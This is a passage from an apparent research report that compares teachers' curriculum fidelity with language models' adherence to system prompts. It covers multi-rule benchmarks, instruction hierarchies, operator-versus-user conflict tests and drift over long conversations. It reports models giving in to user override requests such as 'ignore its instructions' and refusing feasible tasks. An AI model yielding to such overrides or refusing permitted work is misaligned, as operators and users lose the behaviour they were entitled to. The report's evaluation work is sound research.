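| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 94.8% | 94.3% |

At 80 rules, only four of 800 essays were free of violations, and at 120 there were none. A model can follow most rules well and still produce no essays free of violations. If it followed each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time, and violations were independent, less than 2 percent of its essays would follow every rule.

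The formula works well for Qwen 27B. Given the model's result with 10 rules, it predicts 35 percent at 20 rules and 12 percent at 40, close to what Eliav measured. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation predicts 77 percent at 40 rules, but the measured rate was 24 percent. Something besides multiplication lowered the rate, and the table probably understates its effect. The five permanent rules were harder than the word rules and made up half of the shortest list but only an eighth of the list of 40, so the average rule got easier even as the implied per-rule rate fell. The task itself may be part of the reason, since dozens of required words have to fit into one short essay.

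Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used shorter lists and harder rules. The August study gave 15 models between one and 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter throughout or making each sentence longer than the last. The all-rules rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50 percent at seven rules. For 12 of the 15 models, it fell below 50 percent at three or fewer. These results look worse than Eliav's in part because the models followed a typical rule only about 72 percent of the time even when it was the only one. Each additional rule then reduced the per-rule rate to about 92 percent of its previous level.

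Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between pairs of rules was only 0.067. But in the pooled results for eight rules, models followed 40.7 percent of individual rules and satisfied all eight in 5.7 percent of responses. Raising 0.407 to the eighth power predicts that they would satisfy all eight less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Much of the discrepancy can come from averaging over unlike models. If one model follows each rule 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, their average is 50 percent, and the formula predicts that they will follow all eight rules 0.4 percent of the time. But the better model alone succeeds 17 percent of the time, so the true average is about 8 percent. Weak correlations can also add up over eight rules, and some failures were plainly not independent. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible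 tasks they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the rules at once. Other models reached the maximum output length before finishing their answers. When Vasileva allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro a longer output, its limit rose from three rules to five, so the low limits partly reflect the test's settings.

Failures also tended to recur on the same requests. Giving a model five attempts and counting the best one raised its limit by one or two rules, about two-fifths of the gain expected if the attempts had been independent. Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference.

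Dependence is stronger still in realistic work. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 217 tasks with an average of 32.7 checks each, covering system prompts, project documents and tool descriptions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6 percent of the checks and met every applicable one in 28.1 percent of tasks. The product formula predicts about 0.6 percent for that many checks, and would give 28.1 percent only if there were about eight independent rules. Tasks differ in difficulty, one mistake can fail several checks, and the benchmark leaves out rules that a task never triggered, all of which raise the all-rules rate above the prediction. An operator can therefore expect more rules to lower the chance that all of them are followed, but the formula is a poor way to forecast by how much.

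### Earlier tests and progress since 2025

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real adventure-game chatbot and added one to 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain text under certain conditions. They then sent messages that triggered the rules. Pass rates approached zero as the list grew, although the conversations contained no conflicts with the prompt or attempts to trick the model. The reasoning model o3-mini did noticeably better than GPT-4o as rules were added. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are particularly good at finding the relevant instruction in a long context.

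Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68 percent. According to Kutomanov's survey, models declined in three ways: reasoning models such as o3 were nearly flawless up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

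On *AGENTIF* (2025), the benchmark built from real agent applications, models generally succeeded less often as instructions got longer or contained more constraints. Almost no model fully satisfied an instruction longer than 6,000 words. The leaked prompts for chat assistants that Patsakis and colleagues collected average about 5,600 words, so many commercial prompts are in or near that range. But longer instructions also contain more constraints, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects.

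Models have improved a great deal since. Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, reports a rerun of IFScale on 2026 models in a post titled *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The formula makes such a jump less surprising. If a model's failure rate per rule falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, the list can be about ten times as long with the same chance of following every rule. Models have also improved on Vasileva's much harder rules. GPT-5.2 fell below half at two rules and GPT-5.5 at seven, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so at two and Claude 4.7 Opus at six.

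IFScale's rules are unusually easy, though, because a model only has to include a word once to satisfy each one. Eliav had 2026 models write essays under rules that also covered length and structure, and an essay passed only if it followed every rule. A model can score very well on IFScale and still almost never follow all the rules on a list of 80.

There is also no stable estimate yet of how many rules a model can hold. Kutomanov's October study used rules that replace one word with another in meaningless text, and estimated that GPT-4o mini could hold 37 or 38 of them with 95 percent of replacements correct. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), published a month later, revised the statistical method and measured seven smaller models, including GPT-4o mini. Their capacities ranged from 10 to 36 rules, even though only 50 percent of replacements had to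 be correct. The easier standard should have raised GPT-4o mini's figure, so the change of method must have lowered it. Such a study's ranking of causes is probably more reliable than its estimate of capacity.

### Which rules fail first

On IFScale, most errors under heavy load were omissions of a required word. Vasileva also found many near-misses. On a rule about unique words, models scored 78.6 percent with partial credit but fully complied only 28.4 percent of the time. The kind of rule largely determines which error is possible, because a model can miss a word limit by two words or two hundred but can only include or omit a keyword.

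In Vasileva's tests, compliance with rules about structure and order suffered most as instructions were added, falling from its initial rate twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary rules. Models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40 percent of the time across lists of all lengths. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell only from 98 to 90 percent. A model can obey that ban through small, separate choices, whereas a paragraph count depends on the whole response, which other rules may reshape. Compliance tended to fall fastest for rules that a model nearly satisfied but had to keep track of throughout the response.

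Every rule in these experiments was countable, yet their success rates differed enormously, which complicates the division between countable rules and rules about manner. This variation also fits GPT-4o's record in the career-reflection trial, where it failed to elicit the required fifteen responses in nearly every session. Vasileva's study did not test whether "be warm" or "be gently challenging" would still be followed in a long list.

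A rule's position in the prompt seems to matter less than operators might expect, though they often put important rules at the top. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found almost no correlation between position and success. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent pattern in lists of up to ten rules either, and rules in the middle generally did no worse than those at the ends. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, placed up to 20 realistic requirements for business writing in a system prompt, balanced how often each appeared in each position, and found that some models did favour early or late rules. Older work that Kutomanov surveys also found that the favoured end depended on the model, so an average over many models could hide a real effect in each.

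A stronger bias appeared in IFScale's much longer lists. At 150 to 200 rules, models violated late rules noticeably more often than early ones, but at the highest counts errors were spread evenly. One study in the same survey also found that models did better when the hardest constraints came first.

Moving the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message has equally unpredictable results. At 160 rules, Eliav found that the move raised Claude Haiku's per-rule rate by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. An operator would have to test the particular model.

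### Rules that apply only sometimes

Most of these experiments apply every rule to every response. A real system prompt might contain 40 rules, of which only five concern a given message. At a per-rule rate of 97 percent, the formula gives an all-rules rate of 86 percent for that reply, compared with 30 percent if all 40 applied. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in the custom chatbot prompts they collected, so the all-rules rate for any one reply is fairly high in many small products.

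Dormant rules can still cause errors, however, because the model has to recognise which ones a message triggers. Mu and colleagues' game shows that models can fail at this even when the rules are simple. A rarely triggered rule may also be the most important one in the prompt. A homework helper might need its instruction about suicidal pupils once in ten thousand conversations, and an average score across ordinary replies would not reveal that the model had stopped following it.

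The opposite mistake is to apply a rule where it does not belong, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the GPT-4o mini answers that had kept the text's layout, and found that the model replaced words not covered by the rules more often than it missed words it should have replaced. In two-thirds of the answers with these wrong replacements, it had made every required replacement correctly. Those answers would have received full marks on a checklist that covered only whether each rule had been followed. A tutoring model would make the same mistake if it recommended a counsellor to a pupil who said that fractions were killing him.

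### Why teachers and models leave things out

Teachers who omit part of a programme usually do so because they lack something, such as time. In the LifeSkills schools, the timetable often had too little room, and the South African teachers who rarely used group work said that it took too long. These teachers could say what they had dropped and why, even if a reformer might dispute the reason. A head teacher who hears that the last three lessons didn't fit can shorten the course or find three more periods.

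Models rarely have such a shortage, since they can see the whole prompt for every reply. The nearest equivalent is limited room to write, and more room did help DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vasileva notes that the limit of five or six rules resembles the handful of items that people can hold in working memory, but does not claim a shared mechanism. The resemblance is weak evidence for one, because the limit depends heavily on the rules, and Eliav's models followed 20 easier rules fairly often.

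Models have something like priorities. Vasileva included tasks with two rules that cannot both be satisfied, such as avoiding the letter "e" and including the word "telephone". All 15 models showed the same preferences, generally including the required word and breaking the ban on the letter. No one had told them to rank the rules this way, and an operator could not learn the ranking from the prompt.

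The reply seldom shows what is missing. An essay with four paragraphs instead of five looks finished, and a user who has never seen the system prompt has no way to notice the omission. Refusals are an exception, since they at least show the user that something has gone wrong. They were common in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, but Llama and Grok models refused fewer than 1 percent of the feasible tasks they failed.

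Models can sometimes follow a rule they initially dropped. When Ding and colleagues told coding agents which checks they had failed and had them try again, the share of fully compliant tasks rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, though most tasks still contained a violation. A coach gives a teacher much the same kind of feedback, but the operator needs a checker that catches the omission before the user receives the reply.

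Operators can take a rule out of the prompt if software can enforce it directly, for example by rejecting replies over a word limit. Yang and colleagues found that selected requirements worked better than a complete list, which also supports leaving some rules out. When a prompt has more than about 40 simultaneous rules, Eliav recommends splitting them between turns, tools or a separate checking step, but the experiments did not test whether this helps.

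## When several authorities give different instructions

Teachers take instructions from several sources at once. The curriculum sets the topics, the tests reward some topics more than others, the head teacher has views on what a good lesson looks like, parents make requests for their own children, and students press for easier work. In Mrs Oublier's case, the state framework called for discussion while her principal favoured tightly controlled lessons, and she could not have satisfied both in full. The rules in a system prompt all come from one operator, but a deployed model also answers to other parties, so some of its departures from the system prompt may be obedience to someone else.

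The conflict between curriculum and tests is the easiest to measure. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, each American state had standards for what schools should teach and tests that were supposed to match them. *The Association of State Policy Attributes With Teachers' Instructional Alignment* (Polikoff, 2012) reports that the match between standards and tests on Porter's alignment index averaged 0.27 in mathematics, 0.26 in science and 0.19 in English. The scores are low partly because the categories are fine. The mathematics scheme crosses 183 topics with five levels of thinking, which makes 915 cells, so similar content in two documents can easily be classified one cell apart.

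Even so, a mismatch between standards and tests limits how closely any teacher's lessons can match both. One minus the index is a distance between two sets of proportions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from standards to tests can't exceed the distance from standards to lessons plus the distance from lessons to tests. If standards and tests are 0.73 apart, as in the mathematics average, a teacher's two alignment scores can total at most 1.27. A teacher whose lessons match the test perfectly scores 0.27 against the standards, and one who divides the year evenly between the two documents scores about 0.64 against each. An evaluator who looked only at the standards would record a departure in both cases.

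### Which policies reach classrooms

In 1988 Porter and his colleagues proposed that five attributes help to determine whether schools put a policy into practice. *The Policy Attributes Theory*, from C-SAIL, an American research centre that studies standards-based reform, defines them. Specificity is how detailed the policy is, and consistency is how well it agrees with other policies. Authority is the policy's legitimacy, which may come from law, social norms, experts or charismatic leaders. Power is the rewards and sanctions attached to the policy. Stability is how far the policy, and the people and circumstances around it, stay the same. According to the theory, the more a policy has of each attribute, the more likely schools are to put it into practice.

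Authority and power are easy to confuse because both make people comply. A teacher who follows a guide because she respects the people who wrote it is responding to authority, and one who follows it because the state might close her school is responding to power. Surveys suggest that a policy can be stronger in one than in the other. Desimone (2017), in *How do educators perceive policies in their state?*, reported that teachers in Texas and Ohio gave their states' standards comparatively low ratings for authority and high ones for power. In a comparison of three states, Education Next's *How is Policy Affecting Classroom Instruction?* ranked Texas first for power and Kentucky first for authority. These ratings reflect teachers' perceptions and don't show whose lessons changed.

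Polikoff tested four of the five attributes against what teachers reported teaching, using nearly 10,000 surveys from 2003 to 2009. The third column below averages six standardised coefficients, covering alignment with standards and with tests in each of three subjects. A value of 0.22 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the attribute was associated with an increase of 0.22 standard deviations in alignment. The last column is an inference.

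| Attribute | Polikoff's measure | Average coefficient | Nearest counterpart for a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Concentration of the standards on a few topics | −0.21 | How exactly the prompt says what to do |
| Consistency | Match between standards and tests | 0.22 | Agreement within the prompt, and between the prompt and what training rewarded |
| Authority | Not measured | None | Priority the model gives to the operator's messages |
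| Power | Rewards and sanctions beyond those in federal law | 0.10 | None during a conversation |
| Stability | Years the standards had been in force | 0.06 | The same prompt running on the same model |

These results give modest support to a theory that researchers have used for decades. Consistency had the most support, but almost entirely from alignment with tests, where its coefficient averaged 0.41, compared with 0.03 for alignment with the standards themselves. The effect was also small in absolute terms, since an increase of one standard deviation in consistency went with a rise of only 0.015 to 0.03 in teachers' alignment with the tests. Power had a significant coefficient in two of the six analyses, and stability had one in none.

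The negative result for specificity is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because the theory is about how clear standards are and Polikoff measured how narrow they were. Montana's third-grade mathematics standards put half their content into three cells, while Ohio's eighth-grade standards spread half of theirs over 62. If a teacher covers the usual range of topics, her lessons will overlap little with standards like Montana's, however well she understands them. Polikoff concludes that teachers have difficulty implementing highly focused standards when they rely on their current practices alone. The study is correlational and used whatever surveys were available, so it can't rule out other differences between grades and years as explanations.

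Rewards and sanctions can also move teachers in directions policymakers did not want. C-SAIL cites studies in which schools concentrated on students just below the pass mark at the expense of weaker ones. In *Exercising a Bounded Autonomy* (2017), Mary Burkhauser and Nonie Lesaux studied six English teachers who were adapting curriculum materials under a system of public school rankings. The teachers decided how to change the materials, but within limits set by others and with consequences that depended on the results. All six worked under rankings, so the study can't show what they would have done without them.

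### The attributes in a system prompt

Consistency is the part of the curriculum model that applies best to AI systems. C-SAIL warns that when standards and tests disagree, teachers may follow the tests. For an AI model, training corresponds to the tests. An AI tutor whose training favoured complete answers but whose system prompt asks for hints is in much the same position as a teacher whose standards call for reasoning but whose tests reward recall. An operator can remove contradictions within the prompt, such as competing calls for brevity and thoroughness, but can't remove this conflict between the prompt and the model's training.

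Specificity carries over in part, since exact wording can fill a gap in an instruction but may not overcome a habit.

The idea of policy stability applies poorly to AI systems. Teachers need time to learn a policy, and they put less effort into one they expect to be dropped. A model reads the prompt afresh in every conversation, so earlier use of the same prompt doesn't help it. The operator still has a reason to want stability, but mainly in the model, because replacing it can change behaviour that the prompt doesn't cover.

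An operator also has no real power over a model, in Porter's sense, because the operator has nothing to give the model or take away from it. Leaked prompts are full of capital letters and words like CRITICAL, which can read like threats, but no penalty follows if the model ignores them. Any effect they have must come from what the model learned about such words in training. They are therefore closer to a claim of authority, and the developer decides how much authority an operator has.

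### What operators may and may not ask

Developers settle conflicts between instructions with an instruction hierarchy, which puts the developer's rules first, the operator's instructions second and the user's requests third. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formalised the idea in 2024 and trained a model on it. Some of their training examples contained a lower-level instruction that conflicted with a higher one, and the training rewarded the reply the model would have given without the lower instruction. The model was supposed to follow lower-level instructions that were compatible with the higher ones.

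OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instructions the company wants its models to prioritize when they conflict. It uses "developers" for the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, which this report calls operators. OpenAI's own rules rank above operators' instructions, and no operator can lift the most important ones, such as the ban on detailed help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Within those limits, operators have wide latitude to set a persona, restrict topics or change the model's defaults. In one of the document's examples, an operator has asked a mathematics tutor to give hints without full solutions. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model is meant to keep giving hints.

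Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares the operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction without being given a reason, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. In the constitution's example, an airline tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. An employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, though out of context the instruction looks like withholding useful information.

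Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not make it work against those users. Whatever the system prompt says, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere. It should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should refuse to help with illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without authorisation. Anthropic says its order of priority is not strict, because some protections for users outrank the operator's instructions.

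Schools also rank some duties above others. A teacher who stops a scripted lesson because a child has disclosed abuse is following a duty that outranks the script, and the script's author would want her to stop. But nobody has ranked most of her other obligations. She has no written rule for whether the head teacher's preferences about lessons come before the curriculum guide, whereas an AI developer tries to settle such questions in advance for every operator.

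### Departures that the design requires

These rules affect how testers should score adherence. Suppose a phone company's system prompt says to discuss only bills, and a tester sends 1,000 messages, 12 of which describe a life-threatening emergency. One model gives the emergency services number in reply to all 12 and goes off topic in eight other replies. A second model also goes off topic in eight replies, but responds to the 12 emergency messages by saying that it can only discuss bills.

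If the tester scores both models against the text of the prompt, the first gets 98.0 percent and the second 99.2. The scores are reversed when the standard is what the operator was entitled to ask. An operator who looked only at the first set of scores would therefore pick the model that behaved worse. The difference of 1.2 points is small only because emergencies are rare in the test. In a set of messages designed around emergencies, most departures from the prompt could be ones the model was required to make.

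A tester could make the opposite mistake by excusing too much. If the billing assistant refuses to explain a late fee because debt seems sensitive, no developer rule requires this, and the refusal is an ordinary failure. The tester needs to identify a specific rule that outranks the instruction before excusing a refusal. This is easier when the developer publishes its rules, but even a published rule such as "basic safety information" takes judgement to apply. Polikoff's approach avoids part of this problem. Polikoff scored the same lessons separately against standards and tests, and so could see which the teachers were following. A tester could likewise report how often a model followed the operator, and how often it followed the developer when the two disagreed.

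Conflicts between operator and user are simpler. If the operator's instruction is legitimate and the prompt doesn't allow users to change it, the operator's instruction takes priority under the hierarchy, and siding with the user is a failure.

### Tests of operator against user

In *Responses to Curriculum Pressures*, Floden, Porter and colleagues (1981) studied how teachers respond to competing demands. They used policy capturing, a method that infers from a series of decisions how much weight a person gives to each consideration. Conflict tests do something similar with models. The tester puts a rule in the system prompt, has the user ask for something that would break it, and records whether the reply follows the rule or the request.

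*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 32 model configurations. It includes 499 scenarios in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, each run five times. In one, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of conflicts, weighting each category of rule equally. In a separate set of 299 scenarios where the user's request was compatible with the rule, they succeeded 96.6 percent of the time. The conflict itself therefore seems to account for most of the failures in the first set.

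The table gives results for six of the models and the average for all 32.

| Model | All conflicts | Rules about topic and stance | Rules about which tools to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 97.7% | 81.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 97.9% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 95.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 72.6% | 41.3% |
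| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 93.8% | 71.0% |

McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company that stands to gain if operators worry about such failures. Their choice of scenarios therefore deserves scrutiny, since a different selection would give a different average. The scoring looks sound. Programs scored most of the benchmark's scenarios, and the language model that helped score the rest matched human labels on all 300 replies checked. Each scenario has only one user message, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a user keeps asking.

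Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, isolated the effect of the user more cleanly by testing the same rules with and without opposition. They asked 16 models questions about pictures, with rules on style, format and the like in the system prompt. GPT-5.4 followed 83.5 percent of the rules when the user's message was compatible with them and 83.3 percent when the user contradicted them, so the user's opposition can explain almost none of its failures. Compliance fell from 79.4 to 75.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, from 52.5 to 30.4 percent for GPT-4o, and from 60.9 to 8.4 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model.

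An operator who tested Qwen3-VL-32B only with cooperative users would have thought it better than GPT-4o. Smaller versions of the model followed fewer of the operator's rules than it did when users cooperated, but more when users' instructions conflicted with those rules. The 2-billion-parameter version followed 34.8 percent of the rules when the user cooperated and 19.1 percent when the user didn't. Yeo and Kim suggest that the larger versions had become better at following users' instructions, which undermined the operator's.

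*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) found that some models favour the user over the system prompt. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON, a data format, or in plain prose. They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, and used a program to check the replies. With no conflict, all eight models followed the rules at least 94 percent of the time. In conflicts, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 96 percent for the highest-scoring model.

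Part of this could be an effect of position, because the system prompt comes first and a model may simply favour whatever it read last. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore also put both rules in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first. Their measure of authority is

authority effect = share following the system prompt − share following the first rule when both come from the user

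If a model follows the first rule 40 percent of the time when both rules come from the user, and 60 percent of the time when the first rule moves to the system prompt, the effect is +0.20. The effect was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B and about +0.2 for two other models. Two models showed almost no effect. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate place for a system prompt and receives it as part of the user's message. For Qwen2.5 7B and two Llama models the effect was between −0.15 and −0.29, so they followed an instruction less often when it moved to the system prompt.

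This comes closest to measuring authority in Porter's sense, since the words stay the same and only their source changes. Polikoff found no good way to measure authority for teachers. But all eight models have open weights, the largest has 31 billion parameters, and the rules concern only format, wording and style. The results are a warning to operators who run small models themselves, but they provide little evidence about the leading commercial models.

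### Consequences for teachers and training for models

Teachers and models differ most in why they follow one authority over another. A teacher considers the consequences for herself. If her school's ranking depends on the test, she has a reason to follow the test, and if the state abolishes the ranking, she can reconsider the next day. A model faces no consequences for siding with the user. Any rewards that shaped its priorities came during training, and it applies those priorities in situations that the training may not have covered.

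A model that had learned a general principle that operators outrank users should apply it about equally well to every kind of rule. Most models in McCauley and colleagues' test did not. Nova 2 Lite followed 97.9 percent of rules about topic and stance but only 35.8 percent of rules about which tools it could use. Across all 32 models, the models obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5 percent of conflicts, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2 percent. Some kinds of rule may be harder to follow even without a conflict, and the high average compliance in that condition could hide this. But the gaps are wide enough to suggest that many models have learned the hierarchy piecemeal.

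Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues, which found that training models to respect roles often teaches them superficial shortcuts. A model might learn, for example, to favour instructions near the start of the text, which would look like respect for the operator until someone rearranged the text. Making models larger doesn't reliably fix this either. The authority effect grew with size among the Gemma 4 models, but the largest Qwen3-VL model gave in to users most often. What the developer rewarded probably matters more than size.

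The wording of a rule has a large effect on whether models follow it, even though the wording carries no reward or penalty. McCauley and colleagues wrote 99 of their conflicts in several versions. Models followed the rule 78.3 percent of the time when the system prompt simply stated it, and 93.2 percent of the time when the prompt also told them to ignore attempts to override it, along with other clarifications. The firmer wording may resemble the examples from which models learned the hierarchy. It also removes an ambiguity, because a bare rule leaves unclear whether the operator would mind an exception for a user who asks. Some of the failures under the plain wording could therefore be reasonable guesses about what the operator wanted, like those a new teacher makes when a parent asks for an exception and the school has no policy.

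A third version also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal. The average dropped to 85.0 percent, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6 to 41.1 percent. To pass, a model now had to both keep the rule and use the script, so the lower scores don't show that models broke the original rule more often.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues could also predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would follow from its internal activity just before it began to reply. Their predictions were 97 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent from knowing only which rules and phrasings were involved. This doesn't show that the model understood who was in charge, since any system about to do one of two things must register the choice somewhere. When they shifted that activity in the direction associated with following the system prompt, the share of coherent replies that followed it rose from 13 to 53 percent in a test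 with four pairs of rules. A system prompt that stressed its own authority made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, but raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, one of the models that already favoured the operator.

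## How adherence declines over time and what restores it

Most tests of competing instructions use a single user message, so they measure only how well a model follows its system prompt at the start of a conversation. A homework helper that withholds the answer at the first request may give it at the twentieth. GPT-4o exceeded its length cap more often late in the career-reflection sessions than early on. Teachers' adherence also declines, both within a single lesson and over the weeks after training.

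### Within a lesson

Stein, Grover and Henningsen (1996), in *Building Student Capacity for Mathematical Thinking and Reasoning*, compared the mathematics tasks teachers announced with the work pupils then did. The lessons came from QUASAR, a reform project in American middle schools that served poor communities. Trained observers wrote up each lesson using a video recording. The researchers sampled 144 tasks from four sites over three years, taking the longest task in each lesson. The average task lasted 24 minutes.

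The teachers set up 107 of the tasks, or 74 percent, to demand serious thought. In 58 of these, pupils were meant to engage in what the paper calls "doing mathematics", such as looking for patterns or testing a conjecture. In the other 49, they were meant to use a standard procedure while paying attention to why it works.

Of the 58 "doing mathematics" tasks, only 38 percent stayed at that level once pupils began. Of another 49 tasks, 53 percent turned into procedures without the reasons. Easy tasks hardly changed, and when a teacher asked only for a procedure, pupils did just that 96 percent of the time. Only two of the 144 tasks became more demanding than the teacher had made them.

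The outward form of the tasks lasted better. When the teacher wanted several representations of a problem, such as a diagram and an equation, pupils used several 88 percent of the time. They produced explanations in 74 percent of the tasks that required them. Mrs Oublier's lessons also kept the format and lost the reasoning. But the QUASAR teachers had chosen and announced demanding work themselves, so disagreement with the reform probably doesn't explain the decline.

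Coders picked an average of 2.5 likely reasons for each of the 61 tasks that declined. The most common, in 64 percent of cases, was that the hard part had become routine. Either pupils pressed the teacher for explicit steps, or the teacher took over the difficult part. Suppose a class has to find every rectangle with whole-number sides and a perimeter of 36, and show that none is missing. Several groups get stuck, so the teacher suggests listing the widths from 1 to 9. The pupils fill in the list correctly, but they no longer have to work out how to show that none is missing.

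In 61 percent of cases the task didn't suit the class, because pupils lacked the interest or the prior knowledge. The focus moved to correct answers in 44 percent, and pupils had too little or too much time in 38 percent. Poor classroom management was a factor in only 18 percent. Coders judged which factors applied by reading written accounts and choosing from a prepared list, and pairs of coders agreed on 79 percent of decisions on average. The percentages show how often each factor accompanied the decline, but they can't establish how much it contributed.

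Keeping a task demanding seems to take several things at once. In *Mathematical Tasks and Student Cognition*, Henningsen and Stein (1997) report that many supporting factors were present where pupils stayed engaged at a high level. Keeping the task demanding also appears to matter for learning, since Kessler, Stein and Schunn (2015) report that gains on tests of high-level thinking are associated with how demanding the task is as the class carries it out, not as written.

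### Over weeks

School psychologists use "treatment integrity" to mean how faithfully a teacher carries out a plan for a pupil or class, such as a daily reward chart. In a series of small studies from the late 1990s onwards, George Noell, Joseph Witt and their colleagues found that teachers often followed such a plan well just after training, then let steps lapse, and recovered when a consultant gave performance feedback. The consultant tells the teacher which steps she carried out and which she missed, usually with a graph of her record. Fallon, Jaffery and colleagues (2015) cite several studies in which this feedback produced high and stable adherence.

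Many of these studies follow only a few teachers, so they stagger the start of feedback to test whether it works. Barnes, in *Monitoring and Measuring the Treatment Integrity*, observed four teachers using a small-group reading programme for ten to eleven weeks and introduced feedback after either three or five sessions. If each teacher improves only after her own feedback begins, the passing of time is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, results from a handful of volunteers are weak evidence about teachers in general.

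*Evaluating an integrated support model*, a 2017 randomised study of 39 pupils whom teachers had referred for behaviour or academic problems, gives firmer evidence. Each pair of teacher and pupil was randomly assigned either to a package of planning, social influence and performance feedback or to structured weekly interviews. Teachers who received the package carried out more of the plan, and their pupils did better. The study tested the package as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of the feedback, but it suggests that a weekly conversation about the plan is not enough.

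Researchers gave the feedback in most of this work, but schools can't usually count on having a researcher available. Fallon and colleagues therefore had a school's own special education coordinator give feedback to two teachers whose adherence was low. *Increasing Teacher Treatment Integrity Through Performance Feedback Provided By School Personnel* also notes that the feedback visiting researchers gave in earlier studies may not work the same way when a colleague gives it.

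Coaching is a broader form of support. An experienced teacher observes a colleague's lessons and discusses them with the colleague over months. Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan (2018) combined 60 studies of coaching programmes and found an average improvement of 0.49 standard deviations in teaching and 0.18 in pupils' achievement. Larger programmes had smaller effects. The studies mostly measured the quality of teaching, so the 0.49 figure is not an estimate of how much adherence coaching restores.

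### Within a conversation

The clearest evidence that models' adherence declines comes from *SEQUOR*, by Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,446 rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns or sounding snarky, and discarded any that models tended to satisfy without being told. They then ran 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models. They counted a reply as accurate only if it followed every rule in force at that turn.

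| How the rules arrived | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63 percent figure overstates forgetting, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three, and three rules are harder to follow at any point. But even once all three rules were in force, models did worse than in conversations that had all three from the start, so rules seem harder to follow when they are introduced separately.

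In another set of conversations, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its initial level each time, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't prevent a model from following an instruction it has just received. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, perhaps because the conversation already contained many replies written under other rules, though the study didn't test this.

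Some of the decline may be an artefact. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule. Accuracy still fell by 27 percent in the random condition, which avoids this problem because every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns. In a separate check, the language model that served as judge also wrongly failed 11.5 percent of compliant replies. That lowers the scores throughout, but it would create a decline only if the judge made this error more often on later turns.

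All the rules in SEQUOR came from the user. A system prompt normally stays available to the model throughout the conversation, and its position at the top might make it more or less durable than a rule given partway through. Ten of the 11 models tested have open weights and the other is one of Google's lighter models, so the averages probably overstate the problem for the leading models of late 2026.

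In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) used a system prompt to tell the tutor to write Spanish for a beginner, intermediate or advanced learner. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters held 360 conversations of nine turns each. In each conversation, the same model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role.

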